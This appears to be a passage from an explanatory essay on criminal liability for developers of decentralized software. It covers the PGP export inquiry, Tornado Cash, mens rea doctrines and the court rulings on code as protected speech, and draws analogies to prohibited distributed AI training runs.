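# Prosecuting the developers of decentralized software, and what it implies for prohibited AI training

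## The question and the legal terms it needs

Decentralized software keeps working without a company or central server behind it. Anyone can copy it, and it runs on its users' own computers or on a public network that many unrelated people maintain. Governments have nonetheless investigated or charged its developers. In the 1990s the United States investigated Philip Zimmermann over PGP, an encryption program. More recently, Dutch and American prosecutors charged Alexey Pertsev and Roman Storm, two developers of the cryptocurrency privacy tool Tornado Cash. According to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*, Storm's lawyers maintain that he only wrote open-source code and had no control over its later use, while prosecutors argue that criminals used the service to launder stolen money.

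These cases are hard because both descriptions could be accurate at once. At what point does writing or publishing code become a crime?

The answer also matters for artificial intelligence, because some proposals for governing AI would forbid training runs above a certain size, and a loose group of volunteers could try to carry out such a run together over the internet. No prosecution of such a group has come to light. Any assessment of what its members would face therefore relies on analogy with the software cases, and the analogy is only as strong as the similarity between what a particular developer did and what a particular member would be doing.

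### Code, blockchains and AI training

Source code is the text that a programmer writes and a computer translates into instructions it can carry out. It is open source when its authors release it under a licence that lets anyone read, copy, change and redistribute it. Once other people have copies, the authors have no practical way to recall them.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies and extend under shared rules, so that no single participant can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written when someone sends it a transaction. Some smart contracts let their authors alter them, but an immutable contract cannot be changed or switched off by anyone, including its authors.

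Most blockchains are public, so anyone can follow a payment from one address to the next. A mixer is a service or program that pools cryptocurrency from many users to hide who paid whom. Suppose a hundred people each put in one coin and later withdraw one to a new address. An observer can see every deposit and withdrawal but cannot tell which deposit matches which withdrawal. In some mixers the operator holds the coins until users withdraw them, but in a non-custodial mixer the makers of the software never hold or control the users' money.

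AI training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a large body of examples. The computer runs an example through the model, measures the error, shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting numbers are the model weights. Suitable software can load the weights and run the model, and anyone with the weights file can copy it. People usually measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. A thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second without a break for 100 days, would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

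### Six steps from writing code to profiting from it

"He wrote the software" can cover very different conduct. It helps to split it up:

1. Writing code. A programmer drafts the program, and nobody else has it yet.
2. Publishing code. The programmer makes the source code available for others to read, copy and run, without running it for them.
3. Putting it into service. Someone sets a working copy going where strangers can use it, for example by placing a smart contract on a blockchain.
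4. Maintaining it. Someone fixes faults, releases new versions and adds features.
5. Operating a service around it. Someone keeps a system running for users, for instance by hosting its website, running its servers or setting its fees.
6. Profiting from it. Someone takes a share of the fees, or holds an asset that gains value as use grows.

This list is a way of sorting facts, and no statute or court uses it. A person can take a later step without taking the earlier ones. An investor may profit without having written any code, and a stranger may operate a service on code someone else wrote. A person's role can also differ between parts of the same project. A developer who writes an immutable contract cannot maintain it, but may still maintain the website through which most people reach it.

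Profit comes last, although it gives nobody control. It matters mostly as evidence, since a person who earns more when criminals use a tool has a reason to want them to keep using it. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that at a hearing in April 2026, Storm's defence argued that updating and maintaining a lawful tool does not make a developer guilty of helping the launderers among its users. Prosecutors answered that he had both helped the launderers and profited from them. Neither argument depends much on his having written the code.

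AI training fits the list with one awkward difference. Writing a mixer and running it are separate events, and the dispute is about how far a developer is responsible for the running. Under a ban on large training runs, the run itself would be the offence, and it would happen before there were any weights to publish. Someone who only wrote the training software would be at the first two steps, while someone whose machines took part would have carried out part of the prohibited act, perhaps without ever having seen the code.

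### Criminal intent

*Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), an overview for the US Congress, gives the general rule that a crime consists of a forbidden act together with a "mental element". For any federal offence, Foster asks whether the statute requires a mental state, which parts of the offence that requirement covers, and what the words describing the mental state mean. A developer may know that he is moving money but not that he needs a licence to do it, and the outcome can depend on which of these facts he had to know.

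American lawyers usually start from the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote it as a template for state legislatures. The definitions below follow the text in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*.

Purpose is the most culpable mental state. A person acts purposely when his conscious object is to cause the result. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a Supreme Court case about violent felonies, Justice Kagan gave the example of a driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him.

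Under the Code, a person causes a result knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain, even if he does not want it. Kagan's second driver is fleeing a crime and sees a pedestrian in the way. He would prefer a clear road, but he keeps going, knowing that the car will run the pedestrian over. When the question is whether a person knew an existing fact, awareness of a high probability is enough, unless he actually believed the opposite. That rule gives little protection to a developer who suspects that a large deposit is stolen and deliberately avoids finding out.

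A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Justice Kavanaugh's dissent in the same case gives the example of a man who drives at 80 miles an hour through a neighbourhood and hits a child he never meant to hurt. Any privacy tool carries some risk of criminal use. Because the risk must be unjustifiable, whether it is reckless to release such a tool would depend in part on how much lawful use there is to weigh against that risk.

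Negligence, the level below recklessness, means that the person did not notice the risk but should have. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* gives the example of somebody bumping a glass, which falls and hits a person below. Mental state does not matter for a limited category of strict liability offences, which typically involve things like explosives and toxic substances. The reasoning is that anyone handling such items should expect regulation. Legislators could conceivably treat very large training runs the same way, though strict liability would be a poor fit for a group whose members might not know the size of the run they had joined.

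Dutch law has a category, conditional intent, that does not fit neatly on this ladder, and Pertsev's case depends on it. A person has conditional intent when he knowingly accepts a considerable chance that a result will follow. For example, someone might lend a bank card to a near-stranger who offers cash for the use of the account. The lender does not want to launder money and is not certain that he will, but he sees that it may well happen and goes along with it. A considerable chance is not enough if the person did not accept it. Drimble's *Geen voorwaardelijk opzet op witwassen ondanks aanmerkelijke kans* (2026) reports that on 16 April 2026 the Arnhem-Leeuwarden appeal court acquitted a man who had made his bank card available, after about €9,316 had passed through his account. The chance of laundering was considerable, but other facts suggested that he had not accepted it.

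Conditional intent looks like recklessness, since both involve a risk that the person sees and takes anyway. The difference lies in the consequences. Dutch courts count conditional intent as a form of intent, so it can support a conviction for an intentional crime, whereas an American prosecutor who has proved only recklessness has not proved purpose or knowledge. A developer who foresaw criminal use, did not want it and carried on could thus be guilty of an intentional offence in the Netherlands and not guilty of the corresponding one in the United States. (The Model Penal Code also has a rule on "conditional" purpose, about people who plan to act only if some condition comes true. It has nothing to do with the Dutch standard.)

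Wilfulness further complicates the American law. Under the Code, a person who acts knowingly also acts wilfully unless the law shows a purpose to require more, and ignorance of the law is ordinarily no defence. In the US offences that matter here, acting wilfully means acting with knowledge that the conduct is unlawful, which is a stricter test. Matthew Galeotti, as acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, set out a still stricter policy in *Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*, an August 2025 speech to a cryptocurrency audience. He said that prosecutors would not bring charges for regulatory violations such as failing to obtain a money-transmitting licence without evidence that the defendant knew of the specific requirement and wilfully broke it.

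If code is speech, the Constitution may also require prosecutors to prove a minimum mental state. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Supreme Court held that the state must prove something about the speaker's own state of mind, at minimum recklessness, because otherwise prosecutions would deter lawful speech. The Court accepted that even this requirement would make some dangerous threats harder to prosecute. Whether the same reasoning would protect someone who publishes software is unsettled.

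### Conspiracy and aiding and abetting

Few defendants in these cases did everything themselves. Two doctrines let prosecutors reach people who did only part of the act.

Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, and the agreement is itself punishable. If three people agree to burgle a house, and one buys a ladder and another drives, all three are guilty even if the police stop the car on the way. The general federal conspiracy statute requires that one of them take some step towards the plan, but the step can be small and lawful. The agreement can be unspoken, and juries can infer it from messages and conduct. Developers who agree among themselves to run an unlawful service have conspired with one another, even if they never communicated with the criminals who use it.

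Aiding and abetting means helping someone else commit a crime. Somebody who lends burglars a ladder, knowing what it is for and wanting them to succeed, is punishable as though he had broken in himself. No agreement between them is necessary, but the burglars must have at least attempted the burglary.

The required mental state keeps these doctrines from covering every toolmaker. Galeotti said that both require specific intent, meaning that the person must intend to help the crime along, and that a developer who contributes code to an open-source project without such intent is not criminally liable. In his words, "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". That is a fair outline, but courts let juries infer intent from what a supplier knew and then did. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court cleared wholesalers who had sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers,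 because the evidence did not show that they knew of the distillers' conspiracy. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had for years sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed, and had encouraged him to buy in bulk. Both sellers supplied lawful products to criminals, but the drug company's continuing conduct made it hard to believe that it was indifferent to where the morphine went. For the same reason, maintaining, operating and profiting from software tend to matter more at trial than publishing it.

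Dutch prosecutors can similarly charge people with joint commission of an offence or complicity in it. The man with the bank card whom Drimble describes faced both charges.

### What counts as precedent

Most cases about decentralized software are famous but have little legal weight. In the United States, a federal appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts in its region on the points it decided. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* covers one such ruling, which upheld the conviction of a cryptocurrency mixer's operator. The judges decided where the trial could take place and whether the forensic evidence was reliable. Trial judges in Washington now have guidance on those questions, but the ruling does not settle when publishing code becomes a crime.

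A trial judge's written ruling binds no other court, though other judges may adopt its reasoning if they find it persuasive. Judges commonly write such rulings when deciding a motion under Rule 29 of the criminal procedure rules. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* explains that this motion asks the judge to declare the trial evidence legally insufficient for a conviction.

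A jury verdict decides one case, and the jurors give no reasons, so later readers can only guess which facts persuaded them. A guilty plea also decides one case, and usually means that no court rules on the defendant's best argument. When jurors cannot agree on a charge, the charge stays open and prosecutors may try it again. An investigation that closes without charges decides nothing, though lawyers and programmers may still draw lessons from it.

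Zimmermann's case is of this last kind, since he was never charged and no court ruled on whether he had broken the law. A Dutch trial court convicted Pertsev, who appealed. Dutch criminal courts sit without juries and give written reasons, so the judgment shows why the judges found him guilty. But Dutch law has no formal rule of binding precedent, and American courts can ignore the judgment. A jury found Storm guilty on one conspiracy count and deadlocked on two others. The binding American appeals rulings closest to the question mostly came from civil suits over export rules and sanctions, in which nobody's guilt was at stake.

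Policy statements such as Galeotti's carry even less weight than a trial ruling. They guide prosecutors' discretion, and later officials can withdraw them. The Model Penal Code does offer a defence to someone who reasonably relied on an official interpretation of the law that later proved wrong, if it came from the body responsible for interpreting or enforcing that law. Many cryptocurrency developers had relied on regulatory guidance in this way, taking it to mean that non-custodial software needed no licence. Galeotti acknowledged this, and said the guidance could influence charging decisions but might not bind his department.

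## PGP and the investigation of Philip Zimmermann, 1991 to 1996

Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, is a program for encrypting email. Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, released the first version in June 1991, free and with its source code. Of the developers covered here, he came closest to only publishing code, because PGP ran on each user's own computer and did not depend on a service. According to Zimmermann's *PGP User's Guide* (1991), users needed separate modem software to send their messages.

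### What PGP did

Older encryption systems use a single secret key to lock and unlock a message, so two correspondents must first share that key without anyone intercepting it. Governments could afford couriers for this, but most people could not. Public-key cryptography, discovered in the 1970s, gives each person a pair of keys, and a message locked with either key can be unlocked only with the other. The owner publishes one key and keeps the other secret. Anyone can then use the public key to lock a message that only the owner can read. The owner can also lock a message with the secret key, and anyone who unlocks it with the public key knows that it came from the owner.

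Public-key arithmetic is slow, so PGP combined it with a fast conventional method. For each message, the program generated a random key and used it to encrypt the text conventionally. It then encrypted that short key with the recipient's public key and bundled it with the encrypted text. The recipient's copy of PGP decrypted the random key, then used it to decrypt the text.

The fast method in version 1.0 was an insecure cipher that Zimmermann had designed himself. The journalist Simson Garfinkel recalls in *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann* that an international group of programmers spent about a year on a replacement. Because they had the source code, they could swap the faulty parts for better ones. PGP 2.0, released in September 1992, used IDEA, a well-regarded published cipher.

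### Why encryption counted as a munition

In 1991, American law still treated cryptography as a tool of armies and diplomats. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department kept a list of military goods that nobody could export without a licence, as part of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Most of the entries were weapons, but one category covered cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy". The department quoted that wording in a letter to Phil Karn, who had applied to export a disk of encryption code.

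Export controls on encryption were meant to protect the National Security Agency's (NSA) ability to intercept foreign communications, which good encryption makes harder. Americans could use whatever encryption they liked at home. Exporters could get permission for weaker products, as Markoff (1993) reported in *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs*, a New York Times article. In 1992, software companies had reached a deal with the NSA that covered codes experts believed the agency could break easily, but PGP was too strong to qualify.

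A defendant committed the offence if he wilfully exported an item on the list without a licence, or tried or agreed with others to do so. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Covarrubias* (1996), for example, a man was charged with "knowingly and willfully" trying to take weapons to Mexico without a licence.

In *United States v. Ivonne Adames*, an appeal about unregistered firearms, the government conceded that to show wilfulness it had to prove the defendant knew the export was unlawful. The appeal judges explained this requirement by citing an earlier ruling that the list of controlled exports includes items people do not generally know are controlled, and that Congress did not mean to punish innocent or negligent mistakes. That reasoning applies to an email program at least as well as to a gun. The federal appeals court that covers California had reached the same view in 1976, and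 its ruling would have guided a trial in San Jose, where the case against Zimmermann was based.

A conviction could bring up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to letters by Zimmermann's lead lawyer, Philip Dubois (*Dubois' correspondence*). Newspapers and magazines gave lower figures. Reason's *Code Blues* (1994), for instance, reported a possible four years in jail. That figure was probably an estimate of the sentence a judge would have given a first offender.

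### From the release to the end of the inquiry

Zimmermann missed five mortgage payments while writing PGP, which he finished in a hurry because of Senate Bill 266. The bill contained a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could read the contents of messages when the law authorised it. He feared that a ban on strong encryption would follow. In *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996), he explained that he gave the program away so that it would spread widely before anyone could outlaw it, "to inoculate the body politic".

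Zimmermann gives the fullest account of the release in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2001). On 5 June 1991 he sent PGP to two friends, Allan Hoeltje and Kelly Goen. Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider for political activists that people could reach from all over the world. Goen posted it to many bulletin boards, which users dialled into by telephone, and to a Usenet group for source code. Usenet was a network of discussion groups whose messages passed automatically between servers, across borders. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". The tag was only advisory and did almost nothing to limit where the message went, but Zimmermann says he believed at the time that it controlled the routing.

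The two men stayed in touch about distribution. On 26 June Goen posted a memo from Zimmermann, *To PGP Fans* (1991), to a cryptography newsgroup, noting that Zimmermann had asked him to. The memo concerned PGP's use of RSA, a public-key method under an American patent, for which Zimmermann had no licence. That dispute was a civil matter between him and the patent holders, separate from the criminal inquiry.

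The US Customs Service took an interest in PGP shortly after version 2.0 appeared. By September 1993 the inquiry had reached a federal grand jury in San Jose, a panel of citizens that can demand documents and decides whether to bring charges. In *PGP Customs investigation subpoena*, Zimmermann (1993) wrote that Customs attributed the grand jury's involvement to a recent State Department ruling that PGP was not exportable. He also wrote that he was the principal target.

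William Keane, the assistant US attorney in charge, issued subpoenas dated 9 September to two companies. ViaCrypt, in Phoenix, was about to sell a licensed commercial version of PGP. It had to produce its records on international distribution going back to 1 June 1991, a few days before PGP's release. Austin Code Works, in Texas, sold a collection of cryptographic source code called Moby Crypto. Both companies told Markoff that they had no plans to sell abroad. *Subpoena served on Crypto* (Ward, 1993) reproduces the Austin Code Works subpoena and a letter that Ward, the collection's editor, had sent to the NSA. Ward wrote in the letter that he had left out anything a computer could run directly and had included only the kind of source code that American books and journals already carried around the world.

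Zimmermann testified before a House subcommittee that October but, on his lawyer's advice, declined to answer questions about the case. In November 1994 Customs officers stopped him at Dulles airport near Washington as he returned from a speaking tour. They questioned him without a lawyer despite his repeated requests for one, according to the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, which he gave in support of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit against the export rules.

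The inquiry ended on 11 January 1996, when Keane wrote to Dubois that Zimmermann "will not be prosecuted in connection with the posting to USENET in June 1991". The U.S. Attorney's Office extended this to "any individuals" in its *US DoJ Zimmermann Press Release* (1996) and said it would not comment on its reasons. The wider wording mattered because, as Dubois disclosed in *News Release* (1996), a second person had been under investigation throughout. Dubois did not name this person, who had a separate lawyer.

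### What prosecutors would have had to prove

Nobody disputed that PGP had left the country. The hard part was to turn that fact into a crime by a particular person.

It was unclear whether anyone in the United States had exported anything. Goen had put files on American machines, and foreigners or automated servers had copied them from there. Dubois argued in his letters that no law treated a post to the internet as an export, and that an indictment would be the first attempt to establish that it was one. Even after the case ended, Garfinkel complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* that there was still no clear ruling on this. Prosecutors did have a reasonable argument. Someone who puts a file where anyone in the world can copy it knows that people abroad will do so, and an export rule that ignored this would have controlled very little.

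Zimmermann also had not uploaded the program himself, but this gave him limited protection because he had given the files to friends to post, and conspiracy law covers arrangements of that kind. However, a conspiracy to export requires an agreement to export, and the "US only" label was evidence that the friends had agreed only to distribution within the United States. Dubois did not rest the defence on who uploaded PGP, which he wrote was "not the issue".

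The evidence of Zimmermann's state of mind pointed both ways. In the *User's Guide*, which he dated the day of the release, he wrote that the government had made it illegal in many cases to export good cryptography, "and that may include PGP". A prosecutor would have cited this as proof that he knew the rules. The defence would have cited the rest of the passage, in which he described the limits as "volatile State Department policies, not fixed laws", said he would not export PGP where that was illegal, and disclaimed responsibility for other people who did. The ruling that PGP in particular was not exportable came about two years later. But a few paragraphs earlier in the guide, he had asked readers to spread the program as widely as possible and upload it to as many bulletin boards as they could.

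During the investigation, Dubois maintained that his client had meant PGP for US citizens. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), Zimmermann wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world, especially to people who needed protection from their own governments, but could not say so at the time "because it would help the prosecutor prove intent". This is not a confession, because he could have hoped that foreigners would get PGP and still have believed that a labelled posting on an American network was lawful. But a jury that knew of this hope might have doubted that he took the label seriously. His explanation that he misunderstood Usenet is supported only by his own word.

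Any account of why Keane dropped the case is inference. In his news release, Dubois guessed that Zimmermann may not have broken the law, or that the government may have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export or that the export controls were unconstitutional. He also suggested that it may have wanted to avoid a public argument about whether citizens may communicate in complete privacy. Dubois was a partisan, but fear of a ruling that posting was not an export fits the government's incentives well. As long as no court had ruled, companies had to assume that posting encryption software was risky. Prosecuting one popular defendant could have led to a defeat that removed this deterrent for everyone. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), a digest of newspaper reports, adds that Keane decided in consultation with the Justice Department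 and other administration officials. Policy could therefore have played a part, although such consultation would also be expected in a case with this much publicity.

### How PGP spread during the inquiry

The investigation did not slow the spread of PGP. Within about two years of the release, volunteers had translated it into nearly a dozen languages, according to *Zimmermann's PGP* (1993), a press profile that circulated on a mailing list. Amnesty International and other human rights groups adopted it. Zimmermann thought the case helped, and his *Author's preface to the book* (1995) credits the program's "forbidden" flavour with some of its popularity. He was not neutral, and a free, useful program might have spread as fast without the publicity.

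Zimmermann left Hal Finney, an American who had helped write PGP 2.0, out of that preface, and later explained that Finney lived where US prosecutors could easily reach him. Contributors in other countries did not need the same caution. By then PGP contained very little of Zimmermann's original code, so much of what foreigners were using had never been in the June 1991 posting.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also distributed PGP over the internet, after replacing the disputed RSA routines with ones that the patent holders allowed for non-commercial use. MIT tried to limit downloads to the United States, but that failed too. The *pgp-faq*, a user guide, traces PGP's "international" version to MIT code that somebody had exported illegally.

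Printing source code offered a way around the export restrictions. The State Department had already cleared the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of many ciphers. When Karn asked to export essentially the same code on a floppy disk, the department refused. It explained that each listing on the disk was in a separate file, which a user could easily compile into a working routine. A reader of the book could do the same after some typing, so the department's distinction rested on how convenient the code was to use.

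Zimmermann tried to get around the export rules by publishing PGP's code as a book. MIT Press released *PGP: Source Code and Internals* in March 1995. The $55 book contained all the code for a complete version of PGP, in a typeface that a scanner could read. In January the press had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was outside the export rules. It received no answer, wrote again with a ten-day deadline, and went ahead. Zimmermann later heard informally that the agencies involved could not agree.

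By 1995, foreign bookshops were selling PGP's source code as a printed book. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995), a mathematician at the University of Bremen, described rebuilding the program from a scanned copy. He noted that the foreword warned that the book might not be exportable, and that international distributors seemed to ignore this.

In 1997, PGP Inc., which Zimmermann founded after the case, again published source code as a book, this time on a larger scale. Hoffman, who was a manager there, says in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020) that he and the firm's lawyers planned to print the source of its new version in a font designed for scanning, so that sending it abroad could not count as an export violation. Activists bought the 12 volumes, 6,000 pages in all, and took them to Norway to scan. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* quotes one of them, Schumacher,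 as saying that Zimmermann and the company "have no part in this". Both accounts can be true, because the company only had to publish the books, and others could take them abroad.

### The export rules after 1996

The government loosened the controls in stages. In February 1996, five weeks after the case closed, the State Department began letting Americans take encryption products abroad for brief periods. Until then, a Boeing executive who took PGP to the Paris air show on his laptop was potentially committing a federal crime, as Zimmermann had told the House subcommittee in *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann* (1993).

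A bigger change came on 30 December 1996, when the State Department narrowed the Munitions List entry to military encryption and the Commerce Department took over the rest. Commerce's new rule in the Federal Register (1996) described export controls as "essential" to limiting the spread of powerful encryption abroad, and it favoured products with key recovery, a feature that lets the authorities obtain a user's key. In September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed keys of any length for banks and financial institutions in specified countries. In January 2000 the same bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export any encryption product to individuals, firms and other non-government users anywhere. The exceptions were states that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, and people under sanctions.

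Accounts differ on why the government gave way. American software companies had lobbied for years against rules that sent business to foreign competitors, and strong encryption was available everywhere despite them. Bernstein and another academic, Peter Junger, were also challenging the rules in court. Zimmermann calls the outcome a triumph of activism. The programmer Ian Grigg, whom Muffett quotes in *The PGPi scanning project*, called it a "tactical withdrawal", because the government gave up restrictions it could not have maintained and kept the power to regulate.

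The government still uses some of that power. According to *Encryption Export Controls*, Stanford's guide for its researchers, military encryption software is still on the Munitions List. Civilian encryption comes under the Commerce Department's rules, which have a separate class for encryption software. The *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* explains that these rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country. Since a 2021 amendment, the rules have placed almost no requirements on publicly available encryption source code. A publisher has to notify the government by email only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods.

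### Does the case show that publishing code is legal?

Zimmermann's case never reached a judge, so it did not settle whether the government can prosecute people for publishing code, although programmers often cite PGP as proof that it cannot. In 1993 Zimmermann had written that his might become "the test case" on the right to publish.

Keane's letter covered one posting in June 1991. It did not concede that the posting was lawful, and it would not have protected anyone who posted PGP the next day. According to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, Keane stressed that the law had not changed. Dubois warned in his news release that exporting cryptographic software was still illegal and that people who did it would probably face prosecution. PGP Inc., whose founder had just escaped charges, evidently agreed, since it printed 6,000 pages instead of putting the files online.

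Even an acquittal might not have settled whether an internet posting was an export. Jurors could have cleared Zimmermann for lack of wilfulness because they believed he trusted the "US only" tag. The next defendant would have known from the publicity how Usenet worked and could not have used the same defence.

The alleged crime was always export. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, did not think the government would prosecute him simply for developing PGP, and Americans could lawfully possess the program and its source code throughout. But publishing on the internet at home was nearly the same act as publishing abroad, so export rules could in practice restrict publication itself. A series of decisions by officials removed most of that risk for encryption, but officials remain free to write different rules for other kinds of files, such as model weights.

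The government also never accused Zimmermann of helping criminals. It could have investigated this, since the 1993 press profile reported that PGP had frustrated police in California. But the suspected offence concerned where the software went, regardless of what users did with it. His case therefore offers little guidance on when a developer shares responsibility for users' crimes.

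## Court rulings on whether code is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". If publishing a program counts as speech, the government needs a much stronger reason to punish it than it would need to ban the sale of lock picks. Zimmermann's lawyers never had to argue this at a trial, but other people argued it in five main cases that federal appeals courts decided between 1990 and February 2026.

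Judges first ask whether the First Amendment covers an activity. If it does, they ask whether the government may still restrict it, which depends mostly on the government's purpose. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass. A law that has another aim and restricts speech only as a side effect, such as a limit on the volume of concerts in a park, faces a milder test called intermediate scrutiny. The government must have a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires.

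### A program for bookmakers

Martin Mendelsohn and Robert Bentsen sold a program called SOAP, short for Sports Office Accounting Program. It recorded bets and customers' balances, calculated changing odds, and could quickly erase everything. They mailed a copy on floppy disk from Las Vegas to an undercover policeman posing as a California bookmaker. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly send a device for use in bookmaking across state lines. A jury convicted both men of conspiracy and of aiding and abetting, and they received three years' probation.

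The defendants argued on appeal that SOAP was speech, much like an instruction manual. Canby (1990), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the convictions in *United States v. Mendelsohn*. He did not need to decide whether SOAP was speech, because the First Amendment does not protect words that are an integral part of a crime. Under that rule, which predates software, someone who helps a client file a false tax return cannot defend himself by pointing out that he only supplied words. Canby contrasted the SOAP case with an earlier one, in which a defendant who gave seminars on dubious tax shelters could raise a free-speech defence because he left it to his audience to set up the shelters.

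The difference is how close the words come, in time and purpose, to a particular criminal act. Mendelsohn and Bentsen came very close. They knew that most of their customers were illegal bookmakers, Bentsen demonstrated the program to the policeman and offered further help, and they advertised unlimited telephone support. They had also tried to sell SOAP to legal bookmakers but failed. Some ordinary bettors bought it, but Canby held that a few lawful uses did not excuse its main use. He compared the erase function to flash paper, which burns instantly and is popular with both magicians and bookmakers.

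The statute also did not require the two men to know that they were breaking the law, only to know what they were sending. (Mendelsohn probably did know the law, since his former lawyer testified to having warned him.) A companion gambling statute requires an intent to facilitate the illegal activity, and the Ninth Circuit had earlier held that merely selling gaming devices was not enough to violate it. Legislators can therefore make an offence cover more or fewer toolmakers by choosing the mental state it requires.

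Mendelsohn is still binding precedent in the western states, but it is narrower than it might seem. The sellers dealt with one customer at a time and knew what he wanted the program for. Canby accepted that the First Amendment might protect a program in other circumstances, and a programmer who posts code for anyone to copy has a better claim to that protection.

### Encryption source code

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence even for the paper. It withdrew the claim about the paper in 1995, after he sued.

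Fletcher (1999), writing for two of the three Ninth Circuit judges in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, ruled for Bernstein. She held that the licensing rules, by then run by the Commerce Department, were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts distrust prior restraints more than penalties after the fact because an official with unlimited discretion can silence people he dislikes, and applicants may censor themselves to stay on good terms with him. The export rules let officials refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide, but the limit disappeared if they referred the application to the President, and the applicant could not challenge a refusal in court.

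Bernstein could use this doctrine only if source code was expression. Fletcher reasoned that programmers write it partly for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor follows. Cryptographers had testified that they used source code much as mathematicians use equations. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, but argued that code was different because it could control a machine. Fletcher answered that expression did not lose its protection by being mixed with something functional. Otherwise, he said, the government could license speech once computers could obey spoken commands.

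Judge Nelson dissented. He wrote that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt their messages and few of them could understand any of it, so exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech. He focused on what most recipients do with source code, whereas Fletcher had focused on what cryptographers do with it. Later judges have had to choose between these approaches, and the choice would matter even more for model weights.

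Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she expressed no opinion on object code. Snuffle was also an unusually easy case, because it could not encrypt anything without a component that Bernstein had left out.

Her opinion lasted less than five months. In September, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (Hug, 1999) withdrew it and announced that a majority of the Ninth Circuit's eligible judges had voted to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the export rules, which made the dispute moot, so the court never held the rehearing. Fletcher's ruling is therefore not a precedent anywhere, though lawyers and judges still cite it for its reasoning.

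Peter Junger's case produced a ruling that does bind other courts. Junger was a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code but would need a licence to export such code electronically. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that the function of source code overshadows its expression.

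In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) reversed that decision for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. He compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He wrote that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that judges should consider its function only when they weigh the government's reasons for a restriction. For that, he pointed to intermediate scrutiny, which would require the government to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction would actually reduce them. He wrote that national security could outweigh free speech, but the evidence did not yet show whether it did here. He did not apply the test himself. The government had just rewritten its rules, so he sent the case back to the trial court, which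 first had to decide whether Junger could challenge the new rules as a whole.

### DeCSS and the film studios

Film studios encrypt DVDs so that only licensed players can show them. A program called DeCSS removed the encryption, so anyone who bought a disc could copy the film and send it to others. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS on the magazine's website in source and object code. The studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids offering the public technology whose main purpose is to bypass such protection.

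After a judge ordered Corley to take down DeCSS, he linked to other sites that carried it and called this "electronic civil disobedience". The final injunction in *Universal v. Corley* barred him from posting DeCSS and from knowingly linking to copies in order to spread them. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the injunction in 2001.

The appeal judges agreed with Corley that code is speech when a person can learn something from it. They included object code, since experienced programmers can read some of it. But unlike a recipe, which a cook has to read and follow, a program can produce its result when someone who understands none of it clicks a mouse. The judges therefore treated code as a mixture of speech and function. The studios' case against DeCSS depended on what it made a computer do, regardless of what a reader might learn from it. The judges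 compared this to a ban on skeleton keys, which is not censorship even if some of the keys have a slogan engraved on them. They concluded that the law was not aimed at speech and only had to pass intermediate scrutiny.

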